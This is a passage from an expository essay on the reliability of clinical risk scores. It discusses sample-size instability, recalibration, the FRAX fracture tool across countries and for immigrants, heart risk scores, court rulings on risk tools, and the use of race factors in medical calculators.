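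Risk scores avoid this by assuming that characteristics combine in a simple way. A regression model estimates the effect of diabetes from all the patients with diabetes, then applies the same estimate to old and young patients. This adds some bias, because the effect may differ with age, but it greatly reduces variance.

A person's predicted risk can still vary a lot depending on which sample was used to build the score. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of sample size on the stability of risk scores*, measured this variation using the records of about 1.9 million women. For each sample size, they drew 1,000 samples, built a cardiovascular risk score from each in the same way, and compared the resulting predictions for each woman in a separate group. For a typical woman whose risk was 9% to 10% on a score built from all the records, the middle 90% of predictions spanned 1.6 percentage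 points with samples of 100,000 women, 5.2 points with samples of 10,000, and 14.4 points with samples of 1,434, the minimum under a published formula for sample size.

Scores in everyday use come from samples of this kind. The older American score, the Pooled Cohort Equations, used data from 9,098 white women and 2,641 African-American women.

With samples of 10,000, nearly every score had a c statistic between 0.865 and 0.868, compared with 0.868 for the score built from all the records. The scores were also about equally useful for deciding whom to treat at a 10% threshold. A health service could therefore adopt any of them and get much the same result overall, but which women near the threshold took a statin would depend on the score it chose.

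Researchers usually have only one dataset, but they can imitate this experiment by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples of the same size from that dataset, with some patients appearing more than once and others not at all. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, did this with the GUSTO-I records and a model with eight predictors. When they used all 40,830 patients, someone with a predicted 20% risk of death had predictions between 15% and 25% across 500 bootstrap models. When they used only 500 patients, the range for such a person was about 0% to 80%. By the c statistic, the less reliable small-sample model looked slightly better, at 0.82 compared with 0.80 for the full sample.

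The model already included a form of shrinkage called the lasso, which pulls the estimated effects of predictors towards zero. Shrinkage improves estimates on average, but researchers use the sample to estimate how much to shrink, and a small sample gives a poor estimate.

### How many similar patients stand behind a prediction

A patient might reasonably ask how many people like them a prediction rests on. Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, offer a way to answer. If p is the true risk, the frequency of the outcome among N similar people has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. Setting this equal to the variance of the model's prediction and solving for N gives

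effective sample size = p(1 − p) / variance of the prediction.

For example, if a patient's predicted risk is 10% and the prediction varies across development samples with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the effective sample size is 0.09/0.0009, or 100. The prediction is as precise as a frequency observed in 100 people with the same characteristics.

To estimate the variance, the researchers used the fitted model to simulate new outcomes for the patients in the development data, refitted the model to those outcomes, and repeated this 200 times. They applied the method to five models that predict death after a heart attack, all built with the same 15 candidate predictors and the same data, from the 23,034 American patients in GUSTO.

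| Model | Median effective sample size | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 | 63,125 |
| Elastic net (regression with shrinkage) | 1,930 | 59 | 6,299 |
| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | 353 | 3 | 2,595 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 | 942 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 4 | 1 | 1,643 |

In patients from other countries, all five models had c statistics of 0.82 or 0.83. Yet a typical prediction from the random forest was only as precise as an event rate calculated from four patients. At a predicted risk of 10%, that is a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

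The figure of 4 does not show how random forests perform in general, because the researchers used default settings to save computing time and did not tune the model. The ranking also reflects only variance. A model that gave everyone the average risk would have an effective sample size of 23,034 for every patient but could not tell them apart. Logistic regression scores well partly because it makes strong assumptions about how risk varies, and the measure is calculated as if they were correct. The model also determines who counts as similar. Thomassen and colleagues imagine a patient asking "but were any of them women?" after hearing that a prediction is based on some number of people of similar age and health.

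*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recommends that models give an interval with each risk. CRASH, a score for people with brain injuries, already does this. For one hypothetical 54-year-old, it gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval from 48% to 69%. The risk is high anywhere in that range, whereas a doctor would learn almost nothing from an interval of 8% to 89%. Intervals are wider for people with rare combinations of characteristics, so doctors can also use them to see which people a model's estimates are less reliable for.

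What a patient should do now depends on the average of the plausible risks, not the width of the interval, because the expected values of acting and not acting are linear in the probability. If a patient's risk could be anywhere from 3% to 30% but averages 12%, acting is still better at a threshold of 10%. The interval does affect the value of finding out more, for instance by ordering another test before a decision that would be hard to reverse. Accounting for this uncertainty may also change the average, because the usual single estimate ignores uncertainty about the model and can differ from the mean of the plausible risks.

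### Statins for 3.8 million people

These intervals cover only the uncertainty from sampling, not the uncertainty from choosing what to put in the model, which can matter more. In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) compared six ways of calculating cardiovascular risk, using the records of about 3.9 million patients in England. The first, model A, used the same predictors as QRISK2, the score that English doctors then used to decide on statins. Later models added more medical conditions, the calendar year and the region of England. The last, model F, also filled in missing measurements differently.

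With so many patients, sampling error was tiny. For women with a risk of 9% to 10% on model A, the average 95% confidence interval was 9.1% to 9.9%. On model F, the middle 95% of the same women had risks from 4.4% to 16.3%. For women, the most common version of the c statistic was 0.86 on model A and 0.87 on model F.

The researchers estimated that model A would put about 6.7 million people in England at or above the 10% threshold for statins, and that model F would move 3.8 million of them below it. (The paper's abstract describes these people as potentially becoming eligible, but in its results they lose eligibility.)

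Most of this shift occurred because cardiovascular disease became about 4% less common each year during the study, and model A did not account for the trend. Its predictions for patients in 2016 therefore reflected the higher rates of earlier years. Recalibrating the model to recent data would remove much of this bias, which comes from an outdated reference class. Wider use of statins may explain part of the decline, which would complicate the case for withdrawing them. However, the decline was steeper among people already taking statins.

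The trend does not explain all the disagreement about individuals. Model C included the extra medical conditions but not the calendar year, and its risks for the women at 9% to 10% already ranged from 7.7% to 16.1%. Some of these women had conditions or a history of frequent prescriptions that model A left out. For them, the narrower class probably gives a better estimate, since the dataset is large enough to measure the effects of these predictors well. In a dataset this size, unlike in a sample of 500, disagreement is a reason to find out which model is right. Roth and colleagues' procedure could do that once enough outcomes after 2016 were available.

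### When personal information makes predictions worse

Telling a decision aid a person's age or sex can make its predictions worse for some groups, though people who share this information presumably expect better ones. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) built two models to screen 1,152 people for sleep apnea, one with age group and sex and one without. Including these attributes reduced the overall error rate on the development data from 20.4% to 19.4%. But it raised the error rate from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60, and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

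This can happen even without sampling error. In an example from the paper, a disease affects all 25 young men and all 25 older women in a dataset but none of the 24 young women or 27 older men. A model without age or sex predicts that nobody has the disease and makes 50 errors. A model with one adjustment for being young and another for being female cannot represent that the combination is harmless. It makes the fewest errors, 24, when it predicts disease for everyone except the older men. All 24 errors are for young women, for whom the simpler model made none.

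Building a separate model for each group removes this bias but leaves less data for each model. In a test on people who were not in the training data, the apnea model with simple adjustments for age and sex had an error rate 1 point higher than the model without them. Separate models reduced the error rate by 7 points overall but raised it by almost 8 points in the worst-affected group. No method was best on all six clinical datasets. On four of them, the most common method produced significantly more errors for at least one group than the general model or predictions meant for another group would have.

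Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest giving each group whichever model predicts best for it, but *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) shows that the data are often insufficient to identify that model. Cornelis and colleagues predicted which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days, with and without using their age group and race. Adding these attributes reduced errors by about a quarter of a point overall but increased them by 2.2 points among the 696 non-white patients aged 18 to 45. The researchers proved that, with their 13,337 patients, any statistical test of whether errors fell by at least 0.2 points in every group could be wrong at least 40% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

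Under their formula, a test with two yes-or-no attributes, and so four groups, needs at least 16,000 people in each group to detect a one-point gain with an error rate below 25%. For a five-point gain, about 650 per group would be enough to keep the error rate below the same limit. These are worst-case figures, and a test may do better when the two models disagree about few people. But each further yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups into which the same patients must be divided.

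When a test is this weak, the decision to include a variable depends on whether the burden of proof falls on including it or on leaving it out. Suriyakumar and colleagues would avoid asking for sensitive information unless it demonstrably helps. This makes sense for HIV status or an expensive test, because collecting the information is itself a burden. The rule is worse for age in a heart score, because doctors already know the patient's age and know from other studies that it matters. Leaving age out would put a 40-year-old in the same reference class as an 80-year-old, and that also needs justification.

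### Narrow groups and the effects of treatment

Treatment decisions depend on how much a drug would change a patient's risk. That change is harder to estimate than the risk itself because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Researchers usually look for differences in a drug's effect by dividing a trial's patients by one characteristic at a time, such as sex, age or diabetes.

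This one-variable subgroup analysis has three weaknesses. First, it produces false alarms. Even when no real differences exist, 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level have a 64% chance of finding at least one. In 1988, ISIS-2, a large trial of aspirin after heart attacks, illustrated this by dividing its patients by star sign. Aspirin appeared slightly harmful for Geminis and Libras and very beneficial for everyone else.

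The method also misses real differences. If a trial is split evenly between men and women, the estimate of the drug's effect in each sex has twice the variance of the overall estimate, and the estimated difference between the sexes has four times the variance. A trial just large enough to detect an overall effect is therefore much too small to detect a difference of the same size between men and women.

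Even a perfectly measured subgroup may be of little use, because patients differ in many ways at once. Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of deaths at every level of risk but causes a side effect as bad as death in 2 of every 100 people who take it. Patients should take it only if it lowers their risk of death by more than 2 percentage points. It lowers a 4% risk by 1 point and a 40% risk by 10, so the first patient should not take it and the second should. If a trial's results were divided by sex, the average risks might be 11% for men and 9% for women, with reductions of 2.75 and 2.25 points. Both exceed 2, so the drug would be recommended to everyone, including the patient at 4%. A patient who is female, elderly and diabetic also belongs to three subgroups whose results may conflict, as Alfred's classes did.

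The PATH statement (Kent, Paulus and colleagues, 2020), a guide to using trials to predict how treatment effects differ among patients, recommends an alternative. Researchers combine many characteristics into a single score for the risk of the outcome, group the trial's patients by that score, and report how many events the treatment prevents at each level of risk. In the example, this would separate the patients who gain 1 point from those who gain 10. It also replaces dozens of comparisons with one.

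Dividing patients by risk can reveal only differences in treatment effect that follow risk. If a drug works only against one type of tumour, and that type is no more dangerous than the others, this approach will miss the difference. The PATH statement describes models for such cases that let the effect of treatment vary directly with patients' characteristics, but it warns that these overfit more easily and work best when earlier evidence supports the differences. Errors in predicting individual effects also reduce the benefit of personalising. *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* (2024) accounts for these errors when estimating that benefit and applies the method to two large field experiments on encouraging vaccination.

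### Whether an algorithm can find the right group

*Personalized Prediction by Learning Halfspace Reference Classes Under Well-Behaved Distribution* (Huang and Juba, 2025) presents an algorithm that does something close to finding the best reference class for each person. Given one person, it looks for a group that includes them and in which a very simple rule, typically using about two characteristics, makes few errors. On several medical datasets, it was generally much more accurate than a single such rule applied to everybody, and about as accurate as ordinary logistic regression. Huang and Juba note that such a search typically needs a minimum group size, because otherwise a group of one would be a trivial solution. Reichenbach's rule lacked a minimum, and here too someone has to choose one, trading bias against variance.

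Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, argues that deep neural networks can sometimes avoid the trade-off. His argument concerns data with very many features per case, such as images, where each pixel is a feature. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Each feature narrows the reference class, so a network that uses all of them starts from a very narrow class.
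2. Modern datasets also contain many cases, which makes their statistics reliable.
3. Training reduces the network's errors as far as possible, so the network ends up using every feature that helps prediction.
4. The usual training method also favours simple solutions, giving little or no weight to features that do not help.
5. So the network finds a class that is narrow but leaves out irrelevant features, and it predicts new cases well.

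The evidence for the last step is a phenomenon called double descent. As a model becomes more complex, its errors on new cases first fall and then rise, as the theory of overfitting predicts. But once the model is complex enough to fit its training data perfectly, the errors can fall again, often below their earlier minimum. Double descent refutes the view that a model with a perfect fit must predict badly.

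The neural network in the heart attack study does not seem to escape the trade-off. It ranked patients as well as logistic regression did, but its median effective sample size was 193, compared with 2,532 for logistic regression. This is not a fair test of Buchholz's claim, though, because the network was small and had 15 predictors and 23,034 patients, whereas he has in mind large networks with more features than cases. He also limits the claim to predictions such as whether a picture shows a cat, leaving aside the probability of a single event. He concedes that training can fail and that slight changes to an image can make some networks misclassify it.

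The more serious problem is that Buchholz counts information as reliable if it leads to accurate predictions. Accuracy is nearly enough for classifying images, because two networks that each misclassify 1% of pictures can disagree about at most 2% of them. But when the available features leave the outcome largely uncertain, accurate models can disagree about many cases. In Riley and colleagues' full sample, the eight predictors explained only about 21% of the variation in who died, so two models could be equally accurate and still give the same patient very different risks. A network that fitted those deaths perfectly would give a risk near 100% to every patient in its training data who died and near 0% to every survivor, which amounts to putting each patient in a reference class of one.

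## Moving a risk score to people it was not built on

A sample of millions can make a risk score's predictions stable without making them accurate for people from somewhere else. When doctors use a score in a new country, it often still ranks patients well by risk but overestimates or underestimates the risk for most of them.

FRAX is the clearest case. *Advancing fracture risk prediction* describes it as the most widely used tool for estimating the risk of broken bones. It gives the probability that a person will break a hip within ten years, and the probability of a "major" fracture (hip, spine, forearm or upper arm). The inputs are age, sex, body mass index, earlier fractures, smoking and a few other facts, and doctors can add a bone density measurement. More than 80 countries have their own versions, so the same inputs produce different risks depending on the country selected.

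Leslie, Brennan and colleagues (2013) applied eight national versions of the FRAX fracture prediction tool to the same 36,730 women in Manitoba, Canada, and compared the predictions with the hip fractures that followed (*Direct comparison of eight national FRAX® tools for fracture prediction and treatment*).

| FRAX version | Average predicted risk of hip fracture | Observed fractures divided by predicted | c statistic |
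|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 5.1% | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| United States (white) | 3.1% | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| United Kingdom | 3.0% | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| France | 3.0% | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Canada | 2.8% | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| New Zealand | 2.7% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Australia | 2.4% | 1.13 | 0.83 |
| China | 0.8% | 3.37 | 0.81 |

The Swedish version ranks women by risk as well as the Canadian version does, but it predicted nearly twice as many hip fractures as occurred. The Chinese version predicted fewer than a third of the number that occurred. American guidelines recommend treatment for women with low bone density whose risk of hip fracture is at least 3%. The Canadian version put 28% of the women (roughly 10,300) at or above that threshold, the Swedish version about 43% (roughly 15,900) and the Chinese version about 3% (roughly 1,100).

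The ranking still holds because, as FRAXplus' *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, risk factors tend to multiply risk by similar amounts everywhere. If an earlier fracture doubles a woman's risk in both Sweden and China, she ranks above an otherwise identical woman in both countries, even though the risk being doubled differs between them.

A risk score can also rank people less accurately in a new population, but this doesn't always mean that the risk factors matter less there. Kanis, Harvey and colleagues (2024), in *Race-specific FRAX models are evidence-based and support equitable care*, cite two analyses of a large American study of women. The c statistic for hip fracture was between 0.54 and 0.66 among women aged 50 to 64, but 0.75 or more among women aged 50 to 79. Age is a strong predictor, but it is less useful for ranking people who are close in age.

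### Correcting the level and the spread

If only the calibration is wrong, nobody needs to build a new score. Recalibration adjusts the old predictions with two numbers, a and b:

logit(new p) = a + b · logit(old p)

The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The term a corrects the overall level. When b is 1, the formula multiplies everyone's odds by e^a. The term b corrects the spread, drawing high and low predictions closer together when it is below 1 and moving them further apart when it is above 1. A value below 1 corrects an overfitted score, whose predictions are too extreme.

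Take the Swedish version in Manitoba. Its average prediction was 5.1%, while the well-calibrated Canadian version averaged 2.8%. Keeping b at 1, a rough value for a is

logit(2.8%) − logit(5.1%) = −3.547 + 2.924 = −0.623,

and e^−0.623 is 0.536. (Statisticians would fit a to the individual records, but the averages are close enough here.) A woman with a 5% risk on the Swedish version has odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying by 0.536 gives 2.68 to 95, a risk of 2.7%, so she drops below the 3% threshold. So does every other woman whose Swedish figure was between 3% and about 5.5%.

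If the Swedish predictions were also too extreme and b should be 0.8, a would have to be −1.208 for a woman at 5.1% to still move to 2.8%. A woman at 20% would then move to 9.0%, instead of 11.8% with b at 1, and a woman at 1% would move to 0.8% instead of 0.5%.

As long as b is positive, the recalibration formula leaves everyone in the same order, so the c statistic stays the same. Two women with the same old prediction also always get the same new one, even if smoking matters more in the new country and only one of them smokes. Correcting that means estimating the effect of smoking again from local data. Recalibration itself requires data on who had fractures. Estimating a takes enough fractures to estimate the average risk, while estimating b takes enough to compare women at high and low risk.

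Some guidelines avoid part of the problem by using a relative threshold. Leslie and colleagues point out that if doctors treated the 10% of women at highest risk, they would probably treat the same women whichever version of the score they used. Many countries recommend treatment for anyone whose risk is at least that of a woman of the same age who has already broken a bone. Both risks come from the same version, so an error in the overall level of risk largely cancels out.

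But a relative threshold can fail to reflect the harms and benefits that should determine it. Kebaetse, Nkhwa and colleagues (2021), in *A country-specific FRAX model for Botswana*, calculate that this rule would set the treatment threshold in Botswana at a 1.6% to 3.8% risk of major fracture, depending on age. The American threshold for the same outcome is 20%. A drug that halved the risk would prevent about one fracture per 100 women treated at a risk of 2%, and ten per 100 at 20%. Its side effects would presumably be about equally common in both groups.

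### How a country's fracture and death rates enter FRAX

To make a national version, the FRAX team keeps the weights of the risk factors and changes the rates they apply to. For each age and sex, the team matches the average risks of fracture and death to local figures. This is close to changing *a* while leaving the spread alone, except that the adjustment differs with age and involves two rates.

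The death rate is there because people who die can no longer break a hip. If someone has a constant yearly fracture rate f and death rate d, the probability of a fracture within ten years is

f / (f + d) × (1 − e^(−10(f + d))).

The probability that a person has a fracture within ten years is the probability that they either have a fracture or die in that time, multiplied by the share of those events that are fractures. With a fracture rate of 2% a year and a death rate of 2% a year, the probability of a fracture is 16.5%. If the death rate is 15% a year, it falls to 9.6%, even though the person's bones are no stronger.

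The effect can be very large in old age. In *Epidemiology of hip fracture in Qatar*, Abdulla, Alsaed and colleagues (2022) compared Qatar with three neighbours that had similar rates of hip fracture. For a 90-year-old woman with no other risk factors, the ten-year probability of fracture was 8.8% on the Kuwaiti version of the score and 1.3% on the Saudi one. Abdulla and colleagues attribute the difference to the death rates used in each version.

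Local data are often incomplete or out of date. Where nobody has counted other fractures, the FRAX team assumes that they occur in the same proportion to hip fractures as in Sweden. For India, it combined Indian death rates with the fracture rates of Indians living in Singapore. Brazil's first version used data more than 20 years old, and newer surveys found about half as many hip fractures. *A new FRAX model for Brazil* (Albergaria, Zerbini and colleagues, 2023) reports that the update lowered typical hip fracture risks by 26% to 44%, depending on age and sex. The old and new predictions had a correlation above 0.99, so the ranking of people by risk barely changed.

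A country is also a somewhat arbitrary reference class. The new Brazilian version averages data from three cities, weighted by the populations of their regions, although hip fractures were significantly rarer in Belém, in the north, than in the other two. Albergaria and colleagues kept a single version partly because several regional versions with uncertain boundaries would be hard to use. A woman's predicted risk therefore stays the same if she moves from Belém to the south, but may change if she moves the same distance across a national border.

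Qatar's national version of the fracture risk score does not reflect most residents' risk, because it uses only fractures among citizens, who make up about 12% of the population. Citizens had 151 fractures over three years. Among women, the yearly fracture rate was 74 per 100,000 for citizens and 107 for expatriates. Abdulla and colleagues say that doctors should assess expatriates by their country of origin.

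### Which version suits an immigrant

A 70-year-old woman who was born in China and has lived in Sweden for 40 years could be assessed with either country's version of the risk score. In the Manitoba comparison, the Chinese version gave an average hip fracture risk of 0.8% and the Swedish version gave 5.1%. The choice of version could affect her treatment more than anything in her medical record.

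Johansson, Odén and colleagues compared hip fracture rates in Swedish-born and foreign-born women in *Is the Swedish FRAX model appropriate for Swedish immigrants?* (2015). At age 70, Swedish-born women had 450 hip fractures a year per 100,000. Foreign-born women had 239 at the time of immigration, and still had fewer than Swedish-born women after 40 years in the country. Their rate rose by only 0.6% for each year in Sweden. At that pace, it would be about 304 after 40 years and would take more than a century to reach 450.

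The tool's makers draw on this study in their FRAXplus advice about emigrants. They begin with "We don't know", then say that even people who left long ago seem to keep the risk of their country of birth. For people of Chinese ancestry, they suggest the Hong Kong version may be more suitable.

The Swedish study compared immigrants with Swedes, so it supports only part of this advice. It shows that the Swedish version overestimates the average immigrant's risk, but not that immigrants have the same risk as people who stayed in their home countries. Migrants are often healthier than the people they leave behind, so their risk could be lower than that of people in either country.

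American data give some reason to doubt the advice. Lo and colleagues, in *Variation in Fracture Risk Estimation Among East Asian Women* (2021), entered the same 70-year-old woman into several versions of the fracture risk score. Her ten-year risk of hip fracture was 1.4% on the Chinese version, 1.8% on the Japanese, 2.6% on the Hong Kong and 3.2% on the Taiwanese. The American version for Asian women gave 1.3%. Among 3,785 Asian women of similar age in northern California, the observed risk was 1.5%, with a confidence interval from 0.8% to 2.7%. Choosing the version by country of origin would have put a woman from Taiwan above the American treatment threshold and an otherwise identical woman from mainland China well below it.

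This evidence is limited because only 23 of the Californian women broke a hip during the main follow-up, and the records did not divide the women by country of origin. Women from Taiwan might have had a higher risk than the rest. But a version can also be wrong in its own country. *Ten-year re-validation of the fracture risk assessment tool (FRAX®) in Taiwan* found that the Taiwanese version underestimated fractures there when doctors included bone density. If that version is too low in Taiwan and too high for Taiwanese women in California, the emigrants did not simply keep the same risk as women in Taiwan.

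Hip fracture risk also varies widely among the foreign-born. Albin, Hjelm and Elmståhl (2010), in *Lower prevalence of hip fractures in foreign-born individuals than in Swedish-born individuals*, followed about 307,000 immigrants who were already living in Sweden in 1970 and a similar number of people born there. After adjustment for age, the immigrants' odds of a hip fracture between 1987 and 1999 were 0.82 times those of the Swedish-born. This gap is much smaller than the one Johansson and colleagues found, perhaps because nearly 60% of these immigrants came from other Nordic countries and all had lived in Sweden for at least 17 years when the count began. The ratio was 0.42 for women born in Yugoslavia and 0.98 for women born in Denmark. Men born in Norway or Iceland had higher odds than Swedish-born men, with a ratio of 1.13.

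These ratios could be used to recalibrate the score. Suppose the Swedish version gives an immigrant woman a 5% risk. The ratio for all foreign-born women, 239 to 450, would lower it to about 2.7%. The ratio for Yugoslavia would lower it to 2.2%, and the ratio for Denmark only to 4.9%. At a threshold of 3%, a doctor who used the average for all immigrants would wrongly advise a Danish woman with this score against treatment. The ratios for narrower groups need some shrinkage, however, because they rest on fewer fractures. Only 73 of the Yugoslav-born women broke a hip.

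In Norway, where hip fractures are about as common as in Sweden, the pattern depends on which bone breaks. Immigrants there also have fewer hip fractures than people born in the country. But Lashkari, Dahl and colleagues (2025), in *Distal forearm fracture risk in a cohort of female and male immigrants*, found that immigrants from most of Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had more forearm fractures than Norwegian-born people of the same sex, with rates 16% higher for women and 37% higher for men. Women from the rest of the world had rates 24% lower, and the difference for men was not statistically significant. Lashkari and colleagues suggest that men who come to work in construction, fishing and agriculture may have more accidents. If so, part of their risk comes from the work they do in Norway, and a version of the score from their country of birth would not include it.

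Among people in Norway who had already broken a forearm, immigrants were less likely than Norwegians to have another fracture. Semsarian, Omsland and colleagues (2024), in *Subsequent fracture risk in Norwegians and immigrants with an index forearm fracture*, report a rate 7% lower for women from elsewhere in Europe and North America, and 24% lower for women from other regions. These differences are small compared with the effect of the first fracture, which roughly doubles the risk of another. Semsarian and colleagues therefore recommend prevention after a first fracture regardless of the patient's origin.

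They also cite a Swedish finding that the children of immigrants have about the same fracture risk as other Swedes, which suggests that growing up in a country matters more than ancestry. If so, an adviser who knew only that a woman in Stockholm had Chinese parents would do better with the Swedish version of the score. For a woman who arrived from China at 30, that version would probably give a much too high risk.

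Choosing a version of the score by ancestry does not fully correct its predictions in Canada either. The Canadian version of FRAX uses national fracture rates, which include immigrants. Yet Leslie, Morin and colleagues (2021), in *Fracture prediction from FRAX for Canadian ethnic groups*, found that women of East and Southeast Asian origin had about a sixth of the hip fracture rate of white women with the same predicted risk. The United States has race-specific versions, but switching to its version for Asian women accounted for only 40% of this difference.

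Using the birth country's version causes another problem because it also applies that country's death rates. For a 90-year-old Saudi woman living in Kuwait, switching from the Kuwaiti version to the Saudi one would cut her predicted risk from 8.8% to 1.3%, although the two countries have similar fracture rates. A better estimate would combine the fracture rate of people who made the same move with the death rate they face now. Sweden and Norway have the registers to calculate these figures. Where the figures aren't available, a doctor could run both versions and see whether the results fall on the same side of the threshold.

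### Heart scores across borders

Heart risk scores had the same problem earlier. The Framingham scores come from a study, begun in 1948, of residents of one Massachusetts town, and doctors in many countries adopted them. Brindle and colleagues (2003), in *Predictive accuracy of the Framingham coronary risk score in British men*, checked one against ten years of records for 6,643 men. The score predicted that 16.0% would have a coronary event, but 10.2% did, a 57% overestimate. The relative error was similar at every level of risk, so a simple adjustment removed much of it.

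The error was far greater in China. Liu and colleagues (2004) tested a Framingham heart disease score on about 30,000 Chinese adults. Among the 10% of men with the highest predicted risks, the predicted rate was about 20% and the actual rate was 3%. The score still ranked the men almost as well as one built from the Chinese data, with c statistics of 0.71 and 0.74. When the researchers replaced the American averages for risk factors and heart disease with Chinese ones, the predictions came much closer to the actual rates.

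A score can lose its calibration even in the country where it was built, because the population changes. The Pooled Cohort Equations predicted up to twice as many heart attacks and strokes as Americans now have, and PREVENT largely corrected this. Diao and colleagues (2024) estimated that if doctors switched to PREVENT and kept the old treatment thresholds, about half of American adults aged 30 to 79 without heart disease would move to a lower risk category, and fewer than 1% would move to a higher one. About 14.3 million fewer people would take a statin or be advised to take one, and there would be about 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years.

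Treating more people with an effective drug nearly always prevents more heart attacks, so the last figure is no reason to prefer the old equations. It does raise the question of whether the old threshold was right or only seemed right because the equations overestimated risk. The 2026 guideline paired PREVENT with a lower threshold, which implies the latter.

European cardiologists made recalibration part of their risk score, SCORE2, published in 2021. The score takes the effects of its risk factors from 45 studies in 13 countries. Its developers then recalibrated it for four groups of countries, ranked from low to very high risk by their death rates from cardiovascular disease. A 50-year-old man who smokes, with a systolic blood pressure of 140 and fairly ordinary cholesterol, has a ten-year risk of 5.9% in the low-risk region and 14.0% in the very high-risk region. At his age, the 2021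 European guidelines generally recommend treatment from 10%, and recommend only considering it between 5% and 10%.

France is in the low-risk region and Germany in the moderate one, so the man's predicted risk would rise if he moved a few kilometres across the Rhine into Germany. It would fall sharply if he moved from Romania to Spain. His actual risk would not change on the day he moved, but it might later shift in the predicted direction. A study of men of Japanese ancestry that began in the 1960s found the least coronary disease in Japan, more in Hawaii and the most in California. Heart risk thus seems to depend more on a person's new surroundings than hip fracture risk does, so a rule for immigrants that works for one score may fail for the other.

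### Two court rulings on scores from elsewhere

Courts have faced the same question about scores that predict crime. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin. The judge had seen his results from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated him at high risk of reoffending. COMPAS reports where a defendant falls in a comparison group, so even the ranking depends on who is in that group. The group was a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study checking the tool on people in Wisconsin.

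The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited the use of such scores. A judge may not use one to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give other reasons that support the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS score must include written warnings that the tool compares defendants with a national sample, that it lacks a Wisconsin validation study, and that its users must keep checking and adjusting it as populations change. The report must also warn that the scores are based on group data and identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.

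The warnings are accurate but of little practical use to a judge. A judge who learns that a score has not been checked locally still doesn't know whether it is too high or too low. The judge might ignore the warning or discount every score by an arbitrary amount, and neither would improve calibration.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. He argued that nobody had shown them to be valid for Indigenous prisoners. Canadian law requires the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners is "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible". The Supreme Court of Canada held that this duty covers the tools' results, and that the service had breached it by continuing to use the tools for years after learning of the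 concern.

The Court held that, to keep using the tools, the service had to research whether and how far they work differently for Indigenous people. Depending on the results, the service might have to change the tools or stop using them for this group. The Court did not find the tools inaccurate for Indigenous prisoners, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims.

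## Race, sex and ancestry as comparison groups

Ewert complained that nobody had shown the prison tools to be valid for a group he belonged to. Developers of many medical scores try to handle group differences by including race or sex as an input. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, count at least 42 clinical calculators that use race or ethnicity. Since 2019, medical societies have removed it from several of them, including the standard equations for kidney and lung function, and PREVENT leaves it out too. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions are also moving to remove race. But two societies have refused to remove it from their scores for chest surgery and fractures, because they thought the loss of accuracy would be unfair to underserved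 patients.

Three questions are easy to run together here:

- Does the attribute predict the outcome, given everything else the score already uses?
- Does using it lead to better decisions for the people concerned?
- Is using it fair to them?

John Hope Franklin, a Black historian, was walking through his social club in Washington, the Cosmos Club, when a white woman presented her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black, but few of its members were. Chang, Diana and Tolbert (2024), in *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference*, explain her mistake as a bad choice of reference class. Suppose 50 Black people were in the building and 45 were attendants. The probability that a Black person there was an attendant would then be 90%. But every attendant wore a uniform and Franklin did not, and among people out of uniform the probability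 was zero, whatever their race.

Race predicted who worked at the club, but it added no information for anyone who had noticed the clothes. Relying on it also didn't get the woman her coat. The inference could have been unfair even in a club without uniforms, where 90% might have been the best estimate available. Strangers would have kept asking the five Black members to fetch coats, but would rarely have mistaken a white member for staff.

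### Race factors in the American fracture score

The American version of FRAX has separate calculators for white, Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. It multiplies the risk for a white woman with the same clinical profile by 0.43 for a Black woman, 0.50 for an Asian woman and 0.53 for a Hispanic woman. Leslie and colleagues give the corresponding factors for men as 0.53, 0.64 and 0.58.

A profile that gives a white woman a 5% risk of breaking a hip within ten years gives an Asian woman a 2.5% risk and a Black woman about 2.2%. At the American treatment threshold of 3%, a doctor would recommend treatment only to the white woman. A Black woman reaches 3% only with a profile that would give a white woman a 7% risk.

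Without the factors, all three women would get the same figure, somewhere between their present ones. If four fifths of patients were white and the rest Black, the 5% and 2.2% figures would both become about 4.4%, and the Black woman would qualify for treatment. A white woman at 3.2% would drop to 2.8% and no longer qualify. ReachMD reports that among Americans over 65, a race-neutral calculator would raise the share who are eligible by roughly 5 to 9 percentage points among Black, Hispanic and Asian people, and lower it by 3 to 5 points among white people. Many of these changes shrink when doctors also apply other criteria, such as bone density.

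In 2024, a task force of the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research (ASBMR) recommended removing the factors. According to ASBMR (2024), the American version relies mainly on data from older white women, which may hide the risk of osteoporosis (weak, brittle bones) in other patients. Critics also worry that the factors lead doctors to neglect Black women, who already get less treatment than white women at the same risk.

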